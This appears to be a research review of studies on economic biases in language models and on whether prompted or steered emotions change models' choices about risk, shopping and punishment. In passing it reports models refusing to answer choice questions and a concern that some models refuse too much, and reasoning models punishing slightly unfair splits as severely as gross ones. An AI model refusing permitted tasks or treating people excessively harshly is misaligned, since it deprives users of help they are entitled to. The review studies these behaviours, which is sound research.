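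The ten questions about beliefs mostly test statistics and logic. Three test whether the model recognises that small samples are unreliable. The others test base-rate neglect (ignoring, for example, how rare a disease is), the conjunction fallacy (rating two things together as likelier than one of them alone), the gambler's fallacy (expecting a run of heads to make tails more likely), confirmation bias, anchoring and two kinds of overconfidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. Two of the four models showed anchoring, with Claude 3 Opus giving the human-like answer 57% of the time and Llama 3 70B every time.

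Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. Between the older generation and the newer one, human-like answers to preference questions rose by about 27 percentage points, and rational answers to belief questions rose by about 41. Compared with small models, large ones gave rational answers 33 points less often on preferences and 24 points more often on beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Six questions are weak evidence of a trend, and all sixteen questions come from well-known research that the models may have seen in training.

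Forecasting is a better check on beliefs because Bini and colleagues generated new data that no model could have memorised. Each chart showed 40 values of a series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise. If the fraction is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 10. A forecaster who believes the fraction is 0.6 will predict 30, overestimating how much of the latest value carries over to the next.

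People make this mistake, and so did the three small models, especially when the true fraction was low. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true fraction when forecasting the next value but overestimated it when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling them what kind of formula produced the series made even their short-term forecasts worse, although the same information had made no difference to people.

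In the other task, six models saw price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much of 1,000 monetary units to invest in each. People invest more in a stock when the most eye-catching days on its chart had good returns. Bini and colleagues report that this visual salience influenced larger models more than smaller ones, which they call human-like. But the smaller GPT and Gemini models invested less in these stocks, and the larger versions moved only part of the way towards the human pattern. The summed regression coefficients show that only Claude 3 Opus invested more in them.

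*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models of the same era, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5, with published human scores. The stronger models were less prone than people to most of the decision biases in the benchmark. In strategic games, only one model beat the human rationality score of 0.72. This is partly because of how the benchmark scores the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The benchmark counts betrayal as rational when the game has a known end, and rewards cooperation when it has none. Almost every model beat people on the cooperative games, so a general habit of cooperating could explain both this result and the weaker one in strategic games.

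### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Tak and colleagues describe a model, Qwen3-4B, that follows expected value, while Bini and colleagues describe models whose preferences become more human-like as the models get larger. Part of the difference comes from model size, since Qwen3-4B is smaller than any model Bini and colleagues tested, and they found that small models had more rational preferences.

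The models also differed in whether they could reason before answering. Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first. Bini and colleagues used no reasoning models, and their answer template asked for the choice before an explanation of under 50 words.

The type of question probably matters most. Tak and colleagues' gambles were always at least 5% better or worse than the sure sum, so one option always had a clearly higher expected value. In the $1,000 and $2,000 questions, the gamble and the sure sum have the same expected value. A chooser who follows expected value would be indifferent, but the prompt accepted only A or B, so even a slight leaning in the model would determine its answer.

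Bini and colleagues then scored that leaning by a stricter rule than expected value, counting a model as rational only if it took the sure sum both times. If it gambled both times, they classed its answer as "other", although a consistent preference for risk violates none of the four conditions behind expected utility. A model that behaved exactly like Qwen3-4B could have been placed in any of the three categories, depending on how it broke ties.

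In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to choose between a sure amount and an even-odds gamble, with sums of up to £12. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took at least 94% of the gambles that were worth more on average than the sure amount and at most 10% of those that were worth less. When the two options were worth the same, most models gambled only 11–38% of the time. The same model can therefore appear to maximise expected value or to avoid risk as a cautious person would, depending on whether the options differ in value.

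Ties don't explain all of the results. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers on loss aversion and delays, while GPT-4 did not. Both studies also found nearly universal ambiguity aversion when the odds were unknown.

### What has changed in 2026 models

The newest models are mostly closer to Tak and colleagues' description. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a certain payment of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and estimated the certain payment that each model valued as highly as the gamble. For GPT-4.1 it was 7.57 tokens, well below the gamble's average of 10, but it rose to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues treat 9.49 as perfect neutrality, presumably because the payments went up in whole tokens, so a model that switches from the gamble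 to the certain payment between 9 and 10 tokens gets an estimate of about 9.5.

They also rewrote the prompt in 68 ways that shouldn't affect a real preference, such as replacing "50%" with "5 in 10 times". With the versions that varied most left out, the switching points of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 moved by less than a hundredth of a token. Claude Opus 5's switching point was much less steady, moving by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the payments were shown together or one at a time. Claude Opus 5 was also more averse to risk than the others, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and often refused to choose. Newer or larger models are therefore not automatically risk-neutral.

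Loss aversion has also nearly disappeared in simple gambles. Marks and Vollberg's estimates of the loss-aversion index ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across nine models. The classic estimate for people is 2.25, and a more recent estimate from a meta-analysis is 1.96. Neither of these 2026 studies repeats the questions about narrow framing or delays, so those biases may well persist in current models.

The choice with the highest expected value can also be a bad one for the person making it. Suppose a retired couple has $200,000 in savings and could exchange it for an even chance of $420,000 or nothing. The gamble is worth $210,000 on average, but almost any adviser would tell them to refuse it, because losing everything would hurt them far more than doubling their money would help. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to consider only the numbers in a scenario, even when it involved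 legal or moral constraints. They worry that models are splitting into extremes, with some refusing too much and others rigidly neutral about risk. They tested only gambles with even odds, so their results can't show how these models treat a small chance of disaster.

### Shopping, lending and investing

Real purchases rarely come with stated probabilities. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced ABxLab, a system that alters web pages before a model sees them. The researchers had 17 models act as shopping agents, each choosing between two similar products in an online shop. They varied the order of the products, added short messages, or nudges, such as "This product is a best seller!", and in some trials made the ratings and prices equal. Thirty people also made 50 choices each in the version where ratings and prices had not been made equal.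 The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged | Nudged, with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 | +55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | +48.8 | +33.8 | +31.2 | +55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
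| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 | not measured |

Cherep and colleagues call all of these effects biases, which seems too broad. Many shoppers would want an agent to pick the cheaper or better-rated of two similar products. Some of the nudges also carry information. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real saving, and the strongest nudge, a claim that the review site Wirecutter had picked the product, is some evidence of quality. The agents' handling of price is harder to defend. They responded to which product was cheaper, but a much larger price difference had little further effect, so they were not really weighing cost against quality.

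The models' clearest fault is reacting to the order in which products appear, since order carries no information about the products. GPT-4.1 Nano chose almost entirely by position. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly reacted to order at first, but once the ratings and prices were equal, it became 47 points less likely to choose the product shown first. The shopper is no worse off, since the two products are about equally good, but a seller whose product always loads first would lose many sales.

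The human comparison is rough. With only 30 people, the researchers could distinguish only the nudge's effect from zero, so the exact ratios between models and people are unreliable. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a separate experiment by three of the same researchers, which also found that nudges influenced models more than people. Players in a game paid to uncover hidden prizes and then chose a basket. People accepted a preselected basket about 88% of the time, while several models did so 99–100% of the time. When the game made unhelpful information cheaper to uncover, 57% of people used it, compared with 83–100% for most of the 14 models. Models with extended reasoning behaved more like people.

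Lending decisions should be judged by whether they treat applicants equally, which none of the gambling tests could measure. Bini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen and colleagues that found strong racial bias when language models underwrote mortgages. The study also found that instructing the models to decide without bias reduced it.

Evidence on investment advice is less consistent with the late-2026 gambling results. *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026) reports on a study in which Stace Sirmans and colleagues asked 48 models 25 investment questions, each in a neutral and a biased version. One question described a bond as having either a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating or a 10% chance of losing it. The models were more likely to recommend an investment when the wording was positive. Another question gave all the information needed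 to value a stock and added that it had traded at $50 a year earlier, which shifted the models' valuations towards that price.

Schmitt found that newer models were less affected by framing and anchoring but showed much stronger loss aversion. Schmitt reports the direction of these changes but not their size, which makes the conflict with Marks and Vollberg hard to weigh. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. When Marks and Vollberg used stock trades with stated odds, two models picked the option with the higher expected value at least 99% of the time in most conditions. An investment question that leaves room for judgement encourages the model to answer as an adviser, and a model could calculate coin flips perfectly but still have learned that advisers should warn about losses.

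### Which biases recur, and which are peculiar to models

Avoidance of unknown odds is the most consistent bias, appearing in all four of Bini and colleagues' large models and in most of Tak and colleagues'. The preference for certainty when two options are worth the same persists in models from 2026, as does some sensitivity to framing and anchoring in investment questions, though this sensitivity is weaker in newer models. The biases that fade fastest are those that a calculation can expose: errors on textbook probability questions and the extra weight on losses in gambles with stated odds.

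Other departures, such as selling prices below buying prices and a smaller premium for a longer wait, have no obvious human counterpart. In the basket game, some models uncovered nothing before choosing, while others paid to reveal whole rows or searched only along a diagonal. Their final scores could still match people's, so anyone checking only the scores would have missed the problem.

Marks and Vollberg also asked models to rate how winning or losing money would feel. Eight of nine models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, whereas people in the same task rate the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only halfway down. In two models they tested further, the gap mostly disappeared when the model rated all the outcomes together, and it was largely absent from the models' choices. An adviser who asked a model how a client would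 feel about a single loss could still get a misleadingly mild answer.

NTU Singapore's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises a 2025 study in which models answered identical cases far more uniformly than people did, but reacted more sharply to small changes in them. Bini and colleagues' data show the same uniformity. In 52 of the 64 pairings of a large model with a question, all 100 answers fell into one category. A bias that would sway most but not all of a bank's loan officers may therefore lead a model to give every applicant the same wrong answer until someone rewords the prompt.

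## Do induced emotions change a model's choices about money and risk?

Telling a language model to act afraid can almost completely stop it from gambling. Tak and colleagues saw this in Qwen3-4B, a small model that otherwise chose between stated gambles almost exactly by expected value. Steering the model by adding a fear vector to its activations also made it more cautious, but it still gambled more often when the gamble paid better. They compared prompting with steering on five kinds of economic choice, using published effects of incidental emotion on people as benchmarks. The contrast between the two methods was clearest for gambles with known odds, but in some of the other tasks they moved the model's choices in opposite directions.

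### Gambles with known odds

In the human studies that Tak and colleagues use as a benchmark, fear makes people favour a sure sum over a gamble, and anger does the reverse. Both methods of inducing these emotions moved Qwen3-4B in the same directions. Under prompted fear it almost never gambled, whether the gamble was worth 15% less than the sure sum or 15% more. Under prompted anger it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less than the sure sum. Softer wording didn't reliably weaken the effect, and a prompt for "mild" fear could still reduce gambling to nearly zero.

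When the model was steered toward fear, its choices still mostly depended on the payoffs. The fitted utility exponent ρ, which is 1 for a chooser who values every extra dollar equally, fell from about 0.95 to about 0.8 as the steering became stronger. A chooser with a ρ of 1 needs a prize of about $143 to give up a certain $100 for a 70% chance of winning it. The prize has to be about $146 at a ρ of 0.95 and about $156 at 0.8. Very strong fear vectors, however, made the model's choices less responsive to the payoffs.

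The test covered a narrow range of gambles. By the same arithmetic, a chooser with a ρ of 0.8 would need a prize of $211 at a 55% chance of winning to give up the sure $100. That gamble's average payout is 16% more than the sure amount, and no gamble in the test offered that much at those odds. A careful person in a calm mood might also have refused most of these gambles, so the near-total refusal under prompted fear doesn't by itself show extreme caution.

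Fear also changed the fitted probability weights. Under prompted fear, even a high chance of winning had a low weight. With a β of 3 and an α of 0.8, for instance, Prelec's formula gives a 70% chance a weight of about 27%. Steered fear mainly lowered the weights of small and moderate chances and left those of large chances close to the stated probabilities.

The human evidence here concerns happiness, not fear. In *Music-evoked incidental happiness modulates probability weighting during risky lottery choices*, people chose between real-money lotteries after hearing happy music, sad music, random tones or nothing. Their choices differed between conditions in a way consistent with a change in probability weighting. This makes it plausible that emotion can affect how people treat stated odds, but it provides no estimate of how much fear should change a model's choices.

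The contrast between prompting and steering holds better in some models than in others. The larger Qwen3-8B gambled so rarely under prompted fear that Tak and colleagues couldn't fit a stable utility curve. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the fitted curves sometimes separated the emotions more cleanly under prompting than under steering. Models without a reasoning mode often barely responded to payoffs, even when the emotion moved their choices in the expected direction.

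### Possible losses and unknown odds

Medium-strength fear prompts made Qwen3-4B reject every coin flip that could lose money, including an even chance of winning $14 or losing $5, which is worth $4.50 on average. Rejecting such a generous bet is hard to explain as ordinary caution. With weaker wording, Tak and colleagues could fit a curve to the model's choices, and fear appeared mainly as a large, fixed reluctance to accept any risk of loss.

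Steered fear raised the loss-aversion index from about 1 to about 1.5, as Tak and colleagues expected, and also added an entry fee. By this index, the steered model was still less loss-averse than an average person with no induced fear, for whom the recent meta-analytic estimate is 1.96.

Psychologists disagree about whether fear makes people more loss-averse. Tak and colleagues rely on a 2016 experiment in which incidental fear had this effect. *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking* found that the two emotions changed how cautious people were about gains but not how averse they were to losses. If that finding is right, a model whose loss-aversion index stayed the same after fear was induced would have responded as people do.

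One experiment found that sadness weakened people's preference for an urn with a known mixture over one with an unknown mixture. In Qwen3-4B, inducing sadness through a prompt slightly strengthened this preference, while inducing it through steering weakened the preference, most when the prize was large. Stronger steering weakened it further.

Steering appears to have worked here, but the model initially picked the known urn nearly every time. Its preference could hardly move except downward, so almost any vector might have reduced it. Attributing the change to sadness would require a comparison with random vectors. Steered sadness also reduced the preference in the reasoning version of Olmo 3, while Qwen3-8B behaved erratically.

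### Prices and waiting

In people, sadness tends to lower selling prices and raise buying prices, while disgust lowers both. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for its minimum selling price and maximum buying price for the same everyday objects under each emotion.

| Condition | Average selling price | Average buying price |
|---|---|---|
| No induced emotion | $5.17 | $7.89 |
| Prompted sadness | $4.45 | $7.44 |
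| Steered sadness | $5.21 | $9.95 |
| Prompted disgust | $3.18 | $4.82 |
| Steered disgust | $4.12 | $10.14 |

Prompting and steering each reproduced half of the human sadness effect, which is a lower selling price and a higher buying price. Prompting lowered both prices, while steering raised the buying price by about $2 and left the selling price unchanged. For disgust, prompting matched the human pattern on both prices, but steering made the model offer more for a mug or a notebook than it did under any other condition.

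So steering isn't generally the more human-like method. These results deserve less weight than the gambling results, though, because Qwen3-4B set its selling prices below its buying prices even without an induced emotion. Tak and colleagues treat the emotional changes as secondary for that reason.

The same problem is worse for choices between money now and money later. Sadness makes people more impatient, while the effects of joy and fear depend on how the experimenter induces them. But Qwen3-4B's ordinary choices implied that it needed a smaller premium for a longer wait, so it isn't clear what greater impatience would mean for this model. Whichever method Tak and colleagues used, several models under sadness still didn't become more willing to wait as the premium per day rose, so there was no sensible pattern for the emotion to change.

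### The right direction at the wrong size

To compare the tasks, Tak and colleagues divide the change in a model's average answer by the spread of its answers, a measure called Hedges' g. They count a change as human-aligned if it goes in the direction that studies of people predict. Prompting scored higher than steering in Qwen3-4B. However, the measure is highest for the most extreme changes, and they warn that a larger value needn't mean more human-like behaviour.

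Fear has a small effect on whether people gamble. For simple gambles, Wake and colleagues' meta-analysis found an average correlation of about 0.14. If half the people in a group were frightened and half of the whole group gambled, that correlation would mean that about 43% of the frightened people gambled, compared with 57% of the rest. In Tak and colleagues' test, half of the gambles were better than the sure sum, so Qwen3-4B took about half of the gambles without an induced emotion, but it took almost none under prompted fear.

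Such a model would simulate frightened investors poorly, even though its average choice moves in the right direction. It wouldn't reproduce the frightened people who keep gambling, and it wouldn't help predict how much better an offer has to be before frightened people accept it. Steering a model toward fear might help with that prediction, because the model still responds to payoffs.

Both methods also slightly lowered the share of coherence tests that Qwen3 passed, and stronger emotion lowered it more. The fitted curves therefore describe only part of the change in Qwen3's choices, because some of that change is inconsistency.

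In one test, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. When prompted to be angry, it answered "indifferent", reasoning that anger would make it stop caring. When steered towards anger, it took the $30. This is weak anecdotal evidence, because with no induced emotion the model's reasoning also reached "indifferent" before it gave $30 as its answer.

### A gambling game with feedback

Tak and colleagues' tasks consist of separate questions, but an agent that manages money makes many decisions and can learn from their results. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of emotion on a series of decisions using the Iowa Gambling Task. Psychologists introduced the task in 1994 to study patients with damage to the front of the brain.

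The player starts with a loan of 2,000 points and draws from four decks for 100 rounds. Decks A and B pay 100 points per draw but lose points in the long run because their penalties are larger. Decks C and D pay only 50 points per draw but gain points in the long run. A and C have frequent, smaller penalties, while B and D have rare, severe ones. The player has to learn this from the results. The score for each block of 20 rounds is the number of draws from the good decks (C and D) minus the number from the bad decks (A and B).

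Each model first wrote a scene of about 100 words that would provoke anger, without naming the emotion. In one, a friend loses a job after months of hard work and a sarcastic employer ignores the harm. The scene then appeared in the conversation as the model's own answer to a question about how it felt, and the game began. No model was told to act angry. Three people each read 80 of the scenes, which covered four emotions, and identified the intended emotion in 73, 76 and 79 of them. This confirms that the scenes conveyed the emotion, but not that it affected the model fifty rounds later.

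Ho and colleagues used GPT-oss-20b, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with three agent designs. The Query design shows the model a history of past rounds. ReAct has the model write brief reasoning before each choice, and Reflexion has it keep and revise a brief memory of its strategy. They ran each combination of model and design 18 times per condition, with some randomness in the models' answers.

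Most of the calm agents learned something. GPT-oss-20b with Reflexion scored −4.6 in the first block and 12.2 (about 16 good draws out of 20) in the second. After the angry scene, it scored −2.1 and 9.7, and neither score was significantly different from the calm agent's.

Ho and colleagues tested four outcomes for each of the twelve combinations: the score in each of the first two blocks, their total, and the final profit. Only 2 of these 48 tests were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. Both came from Qwen3-4B with ReAct, whose profit fell by 18 percentage points under anger.

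This result doesn't rule out an effect. Moving one draw from a bad deck to a good one changes the score by two points, and the Reflexion tests could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 8 points per block, or three to four changed draws out of 20. Reflexion was also the design that learned most like people, so the evidence is weakest for the most interesting comparison with people. Anger lowered the final profit in ten of the twelve combinations, and both exceptions involved GPT-oss-20b. The combinations aren't independent, but a test that pooled them might have found a modest harmful effect that twelve separate tests missed.

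Ho and colleagues found no general pattern, so they looked for conditions under which anger mattered. Some GPT-oss-20b agents with Reflexion drew mostly from bad decks in the first block. Among these, the angry agents recovered less in the second block than the calm ones. This pattern was weak in Qwen3-4B and absent in Llama.

Ho and colleagues describe this as anger making agents less sensitive to penalties. They also fitted a formula to the GPT-oss-20b agents' choices, in which one number measures how strongly a deck's average past result attracts the agent. That number was lower under anger around rounds 21 to 30, which fits their account. But a deck's average result includes gains as well as penalties, so the data are better evidence that anger slows correction after a bad start than that it makes agents indifferent to losses. The researchers also found this pattern by searching the data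 after their main tests had found little, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

Anger changed how widely some agents explored. The two Qwen models with the Query design tried fewer decks in their first ten rounds, and Qwen2.5-7B began repeating one deck about 11 rounds earlier. GPT-oss-20b with the same design began doing so later. These changes did not consistently make choices better or worse in the second block.

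A prompt overwhelmed Qwen3-4B's choices in Tak and colleagues' study but had little average effect in Ho and colleagues' study. The difference may partly reflect the emotions tested, since Tak and colleagues' most extreme results involve fear and Ho and colleagues concentrate on anger. The kind of prompt probably matters more. A model told to pretend to be afraid can comply by refusing a gamble, but a scene about a friend's dismissal gives no hint about which deck to draw from. By the second block, the conversation also contains dozens of results that do give such hints.

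### Strategic games

In the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, the outcome also depends on other players. It covers seven classic games, including trust games, sealed-bid auctions and an escalation game in which bidders keep raising to avoid losing what they have already committed. They steered 23 small models towards six emotions and measured two things:

Movement = average of |yₑ − y₀| / R

Aligned movement = average of d × (yₑ − y₀) / R

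Here y₀ is the decision without an induced emotion, yₑ is the decision with it, and R is the range of possible answers. The direction of change expected in humans, d, is +1 or −1, or 0 when there is no clear prediction. Lin and colleagues call the two measures normalized drift magnitude and normalized aligned drift.

Suppose a player can entrust between $0 and $10 to a partner. Fear should lower the amount, so d is −1. If fear changes the amount a model entrusts from $6 to $3 in one scenario and from $6 to $9 in another, its average movement is 30% of the range, but its aligned movement is zero because the two changes cancel out. Fear easily sways this model's choices, but not in a consistent, human-like way.

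Lin and colleagues found something close to this. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, emotion vectors moved their decisions by 9–37% of the range, depending on the model, but aligned movement never exceeded about 7%. With step-by-step reasoning, all 23 models showed the pattern seen earlier in Llama 3.2 1B. Random vectors moved decisions slightly further than emotion vectors, but their aligned movement stayed below 1%.

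Much of the emotion vectors' aligned movement came from decisions about whether to reject an unfair offer. For Qwen2.5-0.5B with step-by-step reasoning, aligned movement averaged 6.1% across all the games, but 2.9% without the rejection decisions.

In the escalation game, anger is expected to make players persist and fear to make them quit. Qwen2.5-0.5B's decisions moved by 42% of the range, but its aligned movement (movement in the expected direction) was −1.4%. Lin and colleagues cite this as a case where models reverse the human pattern, but a figure so close to zero points more to no relationship than to a reversal. The maximum possible aligned movement is also low, because only two of the six emotions have an expected direction in this game. If all six moved decisions equally, a perfectly human-like model could reach only a third of its total movement, or 14% here.

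Lin and colleagues call emotion an unstable way to control a model because its effects vary so much between models and games. Gemma 3 4B moved about as much as the average model, but none of its movement was aligned. Stronger steering increased both total and aligned movement in Llama 3.2 3B but barely changed either in Gemma.

Within one model and game, the effects were more repeatable. When Lin and colleagues reran three Qwen2.5 models with some randomness in their answers, 256 of 378 combinations of model, game, emotion and strength differed significantly from the neutral condition, and 71 changed direction between repeats. An effect that a developer confirms several times in one model may therefore not appear in another.

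### How reliable is the human benchmark?

All of these comparisons assume that psychologists know how emotion affects people's choices about risk, but the evidence is mixed. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) is a meta-analysis of 114 effects from 26 articles on happiness, sadness, fear and anger, meant to explain why earlier results disagreed. Tak and colleagues cite it as evidence that fear tends to reduce risk-taking and anger to increase it, though they acknowledge that results vary between tasks. Their main source for this pattern is Lerner and Keltner (2001), but when Lu and colleagues repeated those experiments, the prediction did not hold for risk preference.

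The largest recent experiment found no effect. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) tested about 7,000 people online, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. Some watched film clips chosen to make them calm, happy, afraid, sad, or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted, then made choices about risk for real money. A control group made the same choices without a clip. The clips strongly changed how people felt, according to a separate group who only rated them. But risk-taking didn't differ significantly between the positive and negative clips, or between any of the emotions and the control group.

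This is strong evidence against a sizeable effect of fear, at least when film clips induce it. It is weaker evidence about anger, because no group watched clips aimed at anger alone, and sadness or disgust could have offset anger's effect.

Smaller studies do report the classic pattern. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals*, Chinese students who were made angry took more risks, and those who were made afraid took fewer, in a task where they could win real money. How prone the students generally were to fear or anger made no difference.

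The effect may also be limited to some people. Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, combined three experiments and found that anger was significantly more likely to lead to risky choices among men. Masters et al. (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, likewise found carryover from an unrelated emotional task only in men, and their results cast doubt on some specific links between emotions and risk claimed in earlier work. Tak and colleagues prompt the model to pretend to be "a human", so it isn't obvious whether its choices should resemble those of men or women.

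"Human-aligned" in these studies therefore means that a model's choices moved in the direction that a theory and some experiments predict. This is established for Qwen3-4B when it is steered toward fear in gambles with known odds. It is unknown whether the size of the change resembles anything in people, and for prompted fear it almost certainly doesn't. A model that had learned the theory from psychology textbooks would show the predicted pattern even if most people don't.

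The 7,000-person experiment suggests that incidental emotion has little effect on most people's choices about risk. If so, an agent that reads an upsetting story and then plays the Iowa Gambling Task much as before may be behaving quite like a person. Ho and colleagues instead present the lack of an average effect as a difference from people, based on a 2008 study in which happy players improved faster than sad ones in the early rounds. That study didn't test anger, the emotion in their main comparisons.

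## Do induced emotions change how models judge and treat other people?

Induced emotions change how language models treat other people, usually by making the models harsher or more generous towards everyone alike. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, anger made a small model recommend heavier punishments and sadness made it give more money away, but neither made it rely more on stereotypes. The evidence is weaker for emotions that a model reports having, because the report and the decision may both result from what the model has just read.

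### Paying to punish an unfair split

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on reported emotion, which involved 4,068 model agents and 1,159 people. In each round, one player divided 30 points with another, who had to accept. An observer with 10 points then chose whether to punish the divider, at a cost of 0 to 9 points. Punishment cut the divider's share to zero and gained the observer nothing. The 60 rounds combined six splits, from 15:15 to 20:10 in the divider's favour, with the ten possible costs.

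The main comparison was between 1,017 of the human participants and 4,068 agents, with one agent per person from each of four models (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1). Each agent's prompt described the matching person, including their age, gender and scores for traits such as sensitivity to injustice. Because all the agents were built from only four models, their large number doesn't show how other models would behave.

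The emotion here is integral, meaning that the split itself provokes it and the agents aren't told what to feel. Observers rated the valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how intense) of their emotion from −100 to 100, once after seeing the split and again after choosing. After unfair splits, the models' valence was 19 to 48 points lower than people's. After fair splits, three models reported more pleasant emotions than people did, while GPT-3.5 reported much less pleasant ones. All four models reported higher arousal than people after both kinds of split.

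People punished more as the split became less fair, whereas the models' punishment rates jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then changed little up to 20:10. Overall, o3-mini's odds of punishing were about 12 times people's, and DeepSeek-R1's were about 45 times. If people punished half the time, the models' punishment rates would be 92% and 98%.

People punished less often as punishment became more expensive. The models' rates fell less, and GPT-3.5's rose. The comparison is slightly uneven because only people had money at stake, though all 10 points were worth just a tenth of a yuan.

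The models' response to a 16:14 split is harder to justify. They mostly punished it, even though the only available penalty took everything the divider had. Someone could think the split slightly unfair and still find that penalty excessive. A model that responded this way in a disciplinary role would treat a minor breach much like a serious one.

### How much of the effect runs through emotion?

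Among unfair splits, with cost held constant, observers who reported more negative valence also punished more. The correlation was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.19 for people, so differences in reported valence account for about 53% of the variation in o3-mini's punishing and about 4% of the variation in people's. Observers who reported higher arousal also punished more, and these correlations were about as strong.

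The character descriptions could explain part of this. An agent described as highly sensitive to injustice might report lower valence and punish more often, without either causing the other.

Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of unfairness's effect on punishment passes through emotion. The method fits two equations:

emotion = a × unfairness

punishment = b × emotion + c × unfairness

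Here, a is how much unfairness changes the reported emotion, b is how much emotion changes punishment when unfairness stays the same, and c is the effect of unfairness that doesn't pass through emotion. The indirect effect, which does pass through emotion, is a × b. For example, suppose each extra point of unfairness lowers valence by 10, and each 10-point fall in valence raises the chance of punishment by 3 percentage points. The indirect effect is then 3 percentage points. If a point of unfairness raises the chance of punishment by 8 percentage points in total, the other 5 come from unfairness directly.

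The indirect effect was statistically significant in people and in all four models. In people, its size fell from 0.036 when punishment was cheap to 0.020 when it was expensive, but it rose from 0.039 to 0.117 in o3-mini and from 0.006 to 0.029 in DeepSeek-R1. These figures omit the sign, which only reflects how Liu and colleagues coded the splits. At average cost, only o3-mini had a larger indirect effect than people did.

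Liu and colleagues conclude that a high cost of punishing weakens emotion's influence on people's decisions but strengthens it in reasoning models. A simpler explanation is also possible. If a model punishes almost every unfair split when punishment is cheap, its decisions vary too little for its reported emotion to predict them. Once a high cost makes the decisions vary, the same emotion reports can start to predict them.

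They also trained a program to predict each choice and measured how much each piece of information contributed to the predictions. For people, the fairness of the split contributed most (34%), followed by cost (31%) and valence (21%). For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, valence contributed most, at 43% and 41%. But if a model's reported valence closely follows the split, the program can use valence as a stand-in for fairness, which would exaggerate the role of emotion.

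Mediation analysis can't settle whether induced emotions change a model's choices, because it assumes that nothing else affects both the emotion report and the choice. A language model produces both from the same text, so that assumption is hard to defend.

### Does asking about feelings cause punishment?

To test causation, Liu and colleagues ran the game with and without the emotion reports. Asking for the reports roughly doubled the odds of punishment in people and had a larger effect in three of the four models. The multipliers in the table were calculated from their regression coefficients.

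| Observer | Correlation between valence and punishment | Odds of punishing multiplied by asking |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | 2.0 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 169 |

This shows that the question changes what models do, but not that emotion is the reason. Any extra question changes the prompt and gives the model something to write before it decides. To test for this, Liu and colleagues added a control in which participants solved simple sums and marked the answers on the same kind of grid. The sums didn't increase punishment. The paper's diagram of the model prompts includes this task, but the only results for it come from 66 people. The abstract of an earlier version, *Prompted to Feel, Primed to Punish*, also describes that part of the research as a human study.

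Even a successful arithmetic control in models would not show that emotion caused the increase in punishment. A model that reads about a 16:14 split and writes a valence of −60 has restated, as a number, that the split was unfair. Asking for a valence rating also implies that feelings are relevant to the decision. A better control would have the model rate the unfairness of the split from −100 to 100. If that raised punishment just as much, emotion would not be needed to explain the effect.

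Liu and colleagues' manipulation does not rule out patterns inherited from training text, although they argue that it does. In stories and news reports, people who describe their anger often go on to punish someone. A model could have learned that sequence and followed it after writing a negative number.

The order of the models in the table also fits poorly with the emotional account. If reported emotion drove punishment, asking about it should matter most in the models where the two are most closely linked, but the four models show exactly the reverse order. Liu and colleagues could reply that reasoning models already consider emotion without being asked, so the question adds little. Testing this would require comparing the models' written reasoning with and without the question.

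Other evidence suggests that models' decisions can be inconsistent with the feelings they report. A media release from Harvard's Ash Center describes a study in which leading models reported feeling conflicted about hard ethical trade-offs, then made sweeping, decisive choices.

### Bargaining, giving and welfare

Tak and colleagues avoid the problem of self-reports by inducing incidental emotions through prompts or activation steering. In their version of the ultimatum game, the model responds to every unfair whole-dollar offer from pots of $5 to $15. Sadness and disgust each made Qwen3-4B and most of the other models reject more offers.

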